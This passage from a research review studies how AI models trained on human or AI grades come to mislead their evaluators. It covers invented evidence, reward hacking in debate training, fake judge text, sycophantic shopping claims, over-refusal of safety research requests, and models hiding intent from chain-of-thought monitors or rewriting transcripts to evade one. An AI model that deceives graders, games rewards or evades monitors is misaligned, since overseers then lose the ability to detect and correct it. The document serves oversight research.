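The raters' belief may have been accurate for an earlier model. If that model left a blank log mostly when things had gone well, the raters would have tested as well calibrated on its outputs. The belief is wrong for B, which succeeds half the time. If the raters knew this, they would value each blank log at 0.50, and A would win. Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who knew exactly how a policy behaves, and reasoned perfectly, could score it correctly without observing anything. Real raters, however,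 grade models whose behavior is still changing.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that training favours with the truly best policy. The favoured policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has both a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent score than the best one. Policy B shows deceptive inflation compared with policy A.

**Overjustification** means that a policy has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true score, because it puts too much effort into making its work look good. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could describe the past week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the time to discuss what to do next. If the student describes the work for the whole hour, the advisor is better informed but the student gets no advice.

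The software example can also show this if the raters are more suspicious and believe a blank log means success only half the time. Policy C succeeds 90% of the time and prints only errors, so its successes leave a blank log. Policy D succeeds just as often but prints a very long log every time, which wastes time worth 0.20 to the user.

| Policy | What raters see | True score | Apparent score | Overestimation | Underestimation |
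|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every result | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Always a blank log | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C | Errors only | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| D | A long log every time | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Training favours D over C, although C serves the user better. Making raters more suspicious removes the reward for hiding failures but adds one for excessive proof of success, so it doesn't solve the problem by itself.

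Lang and colleagues proved that if the policy with the highest apparent score is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent score, then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The favoured policy has a higher apparent score and a lower true score than the best one, so the difference between its scores (apparent minus true) is larger. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation (E⁺ − E⁻), so the favoured policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best one. More overestimation with a higher apparent score is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true score is overjustification.

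The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a display that always shows the same events in the same way. It doesn't predict how large the errors will be. The theory also leaves out that many displays let the model tell the rater directly how its work turned out. A model that writes its own explanation controls part of what the rater sees, so it can mislead in more ways than by hiding a log.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could try to correct for those beliefs during training. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the software examples. The corrected training found the best policy in three versions, compared with none for ordinary training. The correction failed in a version with hidden errors. A successful installation there looks the same whether or not the assistant would have discarded an error message, so the developer can't infer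 from raters' choices how much they would mind the discarding. Better statistics may not make up for a display that leaves out something raters care about.

### The first test with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first human experiment on this question in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with standard methods and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. (This is a different Wen from the one whose group tested critiques of critiques.)

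In one task, raters had three minutes to read a question, two possible answers, the passage the question was about, and a model's choice of answer with its argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), so few people could read one in full in that time. In the other, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a coding problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers recruited 35 people for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students with programming experience for the coding task. Raters earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

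The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained on people's earlier judgements of arguments about such passages, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model. As a substitute, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

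| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Raters' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Code | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so greater accuracy explains almost none of the extra approval. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated false acceptance only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

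In the first row, a developer who tracked only approval would have seen a modest improvement of 6.0 points, while raters' error rate rose by 15.6 points. Both can happen only if raters also became less willing to accept right answers. If about half of the answers were right throughout, acceptance of right answers fell by about 10 points and discrimination fell by roughly 30. By the same calculation, acceptance of right answers changed little for the general reward and the code.

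Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained than before. Reduced effort does not explain this. Raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540).

On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the untrained model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model invented plausible statistics and quoted misleading fragments of the passage. Its arguments for wrong answers also contradicted themselves less often, and self-contradiction was the clue that had helped readers most in experiments on fixed outputs.

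The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests. Its wrong programs often passed all of those tests, even though the raters wrote them after training had ended. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, yet the raters' tests found errors only in the untrained model's program.

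Every rater in the reading task saw an argument, so the study can't show whether raters were easier to mislead than they would have been if they had seen only the answer. But the programs came with no explanation and false acceptance rose there too, so hiding a model's explanations would not be enough to prevent the problem. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, and one of them, Llama 2, dates from 2023.

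### A dispute over missing information

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the program had cut each passage in the reading task to about 482 tokens during training, a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified about 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable after the cut. The reward model received none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

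So the language model usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. Training could improve only how convincing the argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the newer Llama 3.1, gave both models the full passage and had the language model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%).

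They attribute the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference. Even so, reward that rises while accuracy stays at chance is unearned.

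In a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often cuts long texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human raters who have no time to check a long document. That is a reasonable way to study such raters, but the original paper presented the setup as ordinary training and did not mention either choice.

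The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect, and developers can predict little from the size of the increase in false acceptance. The human results are still relevant to what evaluators should be shown. Raters who could see the passage accepted more wrong answers from a model that had learned to convince a reward model that could not see it. Because they had only three minutes, the raters may have been judging almost without the passage too.

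The code results are less affected. The software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the code task, the task-specific version of the reading task, or any of the human tests.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

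A perfectly accurate reward can also make the text shown to evaluators harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for right final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew long, tried several approaches to each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Because the reward didn't depend on whether people could understand the solutions, training moved the model away from text that people can check.

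The researchers then trained the model to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The large model alternated between two roles:

- In the helpful role, it earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier.
- In the sneaky role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on both right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds. Tricks that fooled one verifier became training examples for the next, and the model in the sneaky role took longer each round to find new ones.

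Although people took no part in this training, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly over the rounds. By the end, they did as well as they had with the model's original solutions, although the model now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the version trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax".

The sneaky solutions had the opposite effect. People usually caught the obvious mistakes in early ones, which contained several, but their accuracy fell on later ones, which might contain a single flaw, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If it is right, people also tend to miss the errors that a small model misses, and a solution that looks easy to check may still be wrong.

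The method therefore helps raters most when a model is trained to give correct solutions. In this experiment, the researchers knew every answer, so they could reward the helpful role only for correct solutions. In a pilot with the same weaknesses, people became no better at judging the model's solutions when it was rewarded just for convincing the verifier. Developers who don't have an answer key can't apply the reward that made the method succeed.

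The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked with verifiers that had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the large model's computing power. It became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these, and a verifier as large as the model led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that one model could reason in any form and a second could rewrite the result as a clear proof. That might avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training for readability, but they did not test it.

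### Ratings given after the outcome

Another remedy is to let raters see the likely consequences of the AI's advice before they grade it, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *RLHS*. A customer who has just talked to a shopping assistant can only guess whether the advice was good, and the assistant's own words shape that guess. In *RLHS*, a simulator predicts after each conversation what the customer would buy and whether it would meet their needs, and the rater sees this prediction before grading.

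The simulator can be wrong, but it predicts how a purchase turns out without using the assistant's sales pitch, so the assistant can't raise its grade by making the prediction more favorable. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the display now includes an observation that the assistant doesn't control.

Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, gave all the grades in training and simulated the customers and outcomes. Liang and colleagues trained one version of a small model on immediate ratings and another on ratings made with hindsight. Then 200 people used one version or the other to shop for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it had the feature, and everyone rated the assistant again.

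| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest available price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. By this measure, the first assistant's customers would on average have been better off buying nothing.

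Their immediate ratings did not show this. Before people knew the outcome, they liked the two assistants equally well, and their ratings of the first were not significantly related to how much it had benefited them. Once they knew the outcome, their ratings of the two differed by more than a point. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two products had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did.

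This is some of the clearest evidence that a display can hide the effects of training, because real people judged both models with and without the missing information. It doesn't show that human hindsight ratings would train a model equally well. The shopping task was also unusually simple, since a product either had the feature or didn't. Predicting what follows from career advice or praise for a weak essay would be much harder for a simulator. The model's scores on an automatic test of sycophancy, where lower is better, differed only slightly: 68.5% before any of this training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training with hindsight.

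### Debate as a training method

The inventors of debate proposed it mainly as a way to train models, and experiments in which people read debates between fixed models don't test that use. Researchers have begun to test it, but so far with AI judges. Their results may not carry over to people, because Carro and colleagues found in tests with fixed models that debate helped human judges but gave mixed results with AI judges.

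*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that training models to win debates made a judge more accurate. The AI judge answered questions about a story but saw only the passages the debaters quoted, so the debaters had information to reveal. Later studies used mathematics and programming problems, where the judge sees the whole problem but is less capable than the debaters.

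Researchers can imitate training with less compute by having a model write many answers and keeping the one the judge likes best. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) did this with up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions. When the AI judge saw only the answer, choosing the judge's favourite raised the model's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, though the small gains in accuracy were not statistically significant.

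In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report full training at Google DeepMind of a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the job it is supposed to measure, and RLAIF is RLHF with an AI in place of the human raters. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

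In ordinary training, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In debate training, a second copy of the model first wrote a critique of the solution, and the judge then gave eight independent verdicts. For example, if six verdicts favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to use an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed and to insert text written to look as if it came from the judge or a critic. Such text appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

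With a critic, the judge's accuracy held steady for much longer, and the model did not develop the same tricks. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the right answers. The peak was only slightly higher with a critic, but accuracy also stayed near it, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

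The critic learned to mislead too. It was told to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded. When critiques could be any length, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think that without a restriction like this, debate training will usually end with debaters exploiting the judge. But a short limit keeps the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

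Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, saw a similar problem in a smaller experiment with a single training run for each setup. Their model's solutions improved, and with a weak judge they improved more with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it learned to call a solution correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. As a result, the AI judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

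The solutions got better while the verdicts got worse, so debate can be useful for training a model but a poor thing to show someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is right. Letting the solution's writer reply to the critic might help. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to invent quotations, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. When the solution's writer could reply, the verdicts stayed more accurate and the model was almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge, although both sides also resorted to capital letters and bold type.

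### What researchers have repeated on recent models

Researchers have repeated only some of these findings on models released after 2024. The studies by Gould, Wells, Kenton and their colleagues confirm that newer models can learn to exploit a fixed AI judge, but none tested whether the resulting outputs also mislead people. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted incorrect outputs more often after the model was trained, and apparently no one has replicated this on a recent model. The one partial rerun used Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and covered only the effect on accuracy. No one appears to have repeated the human tests of checkable solutions or hindsight ratings either.

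OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. But Chandna and colleagues warn against treating users' feedback as equivalent to grades from paid raters.

The most useful experiment for choosing a display would train copies of one current model on human grades collected with different displays, then test all the copies with fresh raters and an answer key. No published study seems to have done this. The nearest substitute is a smaller test by Kenton and colleagues, which again used an AI judge. The model being trained learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side than when it saw one at a time, because factors other than correctness influenced the judge's choice. This agrees with the finding that style sways AI judges more in comparisons than in separate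 scores.

Kenton and colleagues hid the model's private reasoning from the judge and the critic. A grader who could read it might have noticed the tricks sooner, but training would also have rewarded the model for making its reasoning look good.

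## Company reports on graders that read the reasoning

If the grader of the ball problem sees only "4.1 metres per second", training on the grade affects the forty lines of reasoning only through the answer they lead to. Showing the grader those lines as well means that their wording can also raise or lower the reward. Researchers disagree about whether the extra information is worth that risk. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that they had accidentally let graders see the reasoning during training.

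### What a grader gains from the reasoning

Some faults show up only in the reasoning trace. Suppose a user asks an agent to find three independent sources for a claim. The agent writes in its trace that it found only one, then lists that source and two articles that copied it. The list looks fine to anyone who hasn't read the trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

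Seeing the reasoning also lets graders give more precise feedback. If a grader marks only the answer, 4.1, as wrong, training makes the whole solution less likely, including the correct energy equation. A grader who marks each step can penalise just the line with ⅔, and can withhold reward from a right answer that rests on faulty steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reward model trained on human marks for each step picked out correct solutions to competition mathematics problems more reliably than one trained only on final answers. But they used the reward models to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment didn't test what happens to reasoning when developers reward it.

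### How grading can spoil the trace

Suppose an honest list with one source earns a reward of 0.6, and a padded list earns 1, or 0 if the trace admits the padding. A model then earns the most by padding the list without admitting it in the trace. Training can therefore remove the admission and leave the padding, in which case an auditor who used to catch every padded list by reading traces would catch none.

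OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can, if the training goes far enough, teach the model to hide its intent while it continues to cheat. This reduces monitorability, which is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning.

The incentive to hide the padding disappears if the grader can catch it another way, such as by opening the sources. The danger is greatest when only the trace reveals a fault, which is also when a grader most needs the trace.

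### OpenAI's accidental grading

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had accidentally graded some reasoning while training models it later released. In the announcement, which co-founder Brockman (2026) shared, the company repeated its policy of not penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of OpenAI's analysis of accidental grading of models' chain of thought (CoT) and published an assessment. According to that assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the graders were language models that read and scored transcripts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts at tasks. OpenAI found the accidental grading after building a system to detect it and running that system on past training.

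OpenAI argued that the grading had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. That score comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The metric, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call g-mean², multiplies two rates:

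g-mean² = share of bad cases flagged × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0.

OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so an improvement from another part of training could be hiding damage from the grading.

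### What a before-and-after check can miss

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. It wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. Given the checks, a large effect on monitorability is unlikely, but they could easily miss a small or narrow one.

In the comparison of graders, one that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders without the reasoning agreed when their prompts differed slightly. If slightly different prompts change 3% of verdicts, to use Redwood's illustration, the comparison can't rule out that the reasoning changed another 1%. That could matter in a very long training run. Redwood guesses that training might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens.

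Redwood also describes a scenario in which 0.1% of the affected traces mention a goal of gaining power, and the grader lowers the score only for those traces. That would be 15 attempts in every million. (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score would then stay the same.

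Reading traces could reveal the change, but only if someone reads enough of them. A person who reads 1,000 of the affected traces from before the change has a 37% chance of finding no such remark, so finding none in 1,000 later traces would be weak evidence of the change. They would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

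OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately put training pressure on reasoning. All but one of them affected more samples than the accidental grading did for any released model. The properties that OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. But rare remarks about goals might disappear with much less training.

Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the grading taught the models to leave out remarks about power-seeking or other worrying topics. Even if it did, Redwood expects the trace would probably still reveal an attempt to do harm. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals. Redwood also notes that its conclusion depends on trusting OpenAI, and that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

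### Anthropic's disclosures

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. In April 2026, in a risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating computers through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

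Anthropic published new estimates in August, which the commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes and describes as lower bounds.

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The August figures include only exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may explain why the figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April. Anthropic admitted that it had believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more. The investment platform Webull reports that new controls are meant to bring exposure below 0.1%.

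According to Zvi, Anthropic now believes that the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, based on results from SHADE-Arena. This test gives a model a secret task alongside its main one and measures how often it completes both unnoticed. In April, Anthropic reported that the success rate on transcripts with long reasoning had risen from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. A similar internal test showed no consistent change. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, so the rise alone isn't proof that the exposure caused it.

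Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised the company for letting this happen. A separate error had already exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and Redwood argued that Anthropic should have changed its procedures then. It estimated that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a reasonably reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

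Redwood suggested inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of all inputs contain reasoning, a sample of that size would miss the problem about 0.02% of the time. It would miss the smaller error at least 99% of the time. For rare leaks, Redwood proposed changing only the reasoning in many transcripts and checking whether the reward changes, which would also show whether the exposed text influenced the score.

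Anthropic appears not to have answered the criticism directly. Readers of the Alignment Forum version, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, disagreed about how much the exposure mattered. One argued that the reward on such tasks depends on whether the model completed the work, not on its reasoning. Another replied that a reward model would naturally give a lower score to a stated intention to cheat. Both could be right about different episodes. A program that checks the value in a spreadsheet cell doesn't use the reasoning, but Anthropic said that in some cases preference models, which score a model's text, had access to it.

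### Which parts apply to human graders

The graders in these incidents were AI models and programs, but the central argument also applies to people, because training responds to the score no matter who gives it. If people mark down traces that admit to a shortcut, a reward model that reads traces can learn to do the same. People's tastes could also shape the traces. In the planted-error experiment by Lim and colleagues, readers most liked traces that began with a plan, but they checked those traces poorly. A model rewarded for pleasing those readers might begin more of its traces with a plan.

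The size of the effect may be quite different with human graders. An AI grader can process every trace in full, while people often skim long ones. Human grades are also scarce. A remark that appears in one trace in 1,000 would appear in about ten of 10,000 graded outputs, which may be too few for a reward model to learn from.

Developers would also have more trouble measuring the effect of showing the reasoning to human graders. They can run an AI grader on the same transcript with and without the reasoning, but a person who has read the reasoning can't forget it, so developers would need two groups of people. If both groups accepted about half of the outputs, each would have to give about 20,000 grades before a difference of one percentage point between them was twice its standard error.

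Human grading allows a compromise in which raters read the trace, but the reward model that learns from their grades sees only the prompt and the output. Raters could still use the trace to judge the output, and the reward would not depend directly on the trace's wording. However, a misleading trace could still persuade raters to approve a bad output. The reward model would also have to learn from a rejected 4.1 without seeing the ⅔ in the trace that explained the rejection. Researchers don't seem to have tested this arrangement.

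### Separating graders from auditors

In a stricter arrangement, graders never see the reasoning trace. They see the prompt, the output and perhaps source evidence, and their scores become the reward. Auditors read the traces and report to the developer, but their findings do not affect the reward. If an auditor finds that a model answered 4.1 to please the student, the developer does not penalize the trace and instead asks why the graders approved the answer. One fix might be to give the graders a table of formulas.

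Anthropic similarly reports that it does not train directly against the monitors it uses during training and deployment, or against its alignment audits. When one of these reveals a problem, the company builds a simple test that reproduces it, develops a fix using that test, and trains on data from a different source. It can then use the original monitor as an independent check. For example, when Claude refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, Anthropic traced the problem to an imbalance in its training data and corrected the imbalance without training on safety research requests.

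One of Anthropic's experiments illustrates why the monitor's findings should stay out of training. The company asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of cheating to make the cheating harder for a monitor to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still detected every type of cheating often enough to raise a severe alert. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, about 40% of the types fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically difficult for the monitor because its models don't get such feedback in training. Rewarding a model for passing the monitor would give it a cruder form of that feedback over many more attempts.

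Training and auditing are never completely separate, because developers act on what auditors find. Anthropic warns that repeatedly adjusting training in response to a test can have much the same effect as training on the test. A developer who tries ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the fewest alarming reasoning traces may have chosen the version whose traces leave out the most.

The main drawback is that graders miss errors they could have seen in the trace. At the rates in the small experiment by Lim and colleagues, graders would miss about 36 more of every 100 errors if they saw a direct answer instead of a plain trace. Auditors can't make up for this by correcting grades one at a time. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 graded outputs have faults that only their traces reveal, and auditors read 1% of the traces. They would see about 50 of those faults, perhaps enough to recognise a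 pattern, but the other 4,950 outputs would keep their undeserved grades.

A developer can recover some of the lost information by asking the model to include a worked solution in its answer. Graders could then mark each step without seeing the separate reasoning trace. Training on their grades would push the model toward solutions that please them, so auditors would still need the trace.

Auditors also depend on the model writing down what matters. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a small model trained to decide loan applications by a simple bias, such as approving all Canadians. The model learned the bias but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, and relies on the narrower claim that when a task requires a long sequence of reasoning, the model can't do most of it without writing it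 down. That claim doesn't cover approving every Canadian or agreeing with a student, because neither requires a long sequence of reasoning.

### How grades on outputs can still change traces

Hiding the trace from graders removes only the direct pressure on it. A model may not clearly distinguish its private reasoning from its answer, so if graders penalise an answer for admitting to a shortcut, the model may learn to avoid such admissions in its reasoning as well as its answers. Mythos Preview's answers to users also sometimes included text that resembled private reasoning. Anthropic notes that training such text to be more user-friendly could make the private reasoning more user-friendly too, and less revealing.

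Models can also inherit habits from earlier models' reasoning. Anthropic began Mythos Preview's training on reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and filters with access to the reasoning had selected some of the transcripts. Comparing a model before and after one stage of reinforcement learning can't detect damage that was there before the stage began.

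These indirect effects may be larger than those of the accidents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models reveal significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's training, but that accidental grading is not the main cause. Redwood therefore warns against focusing too much on keeping traces out of the reward. Developers also need to keep measuring monitorability, even when they believe no grader has seen the reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.
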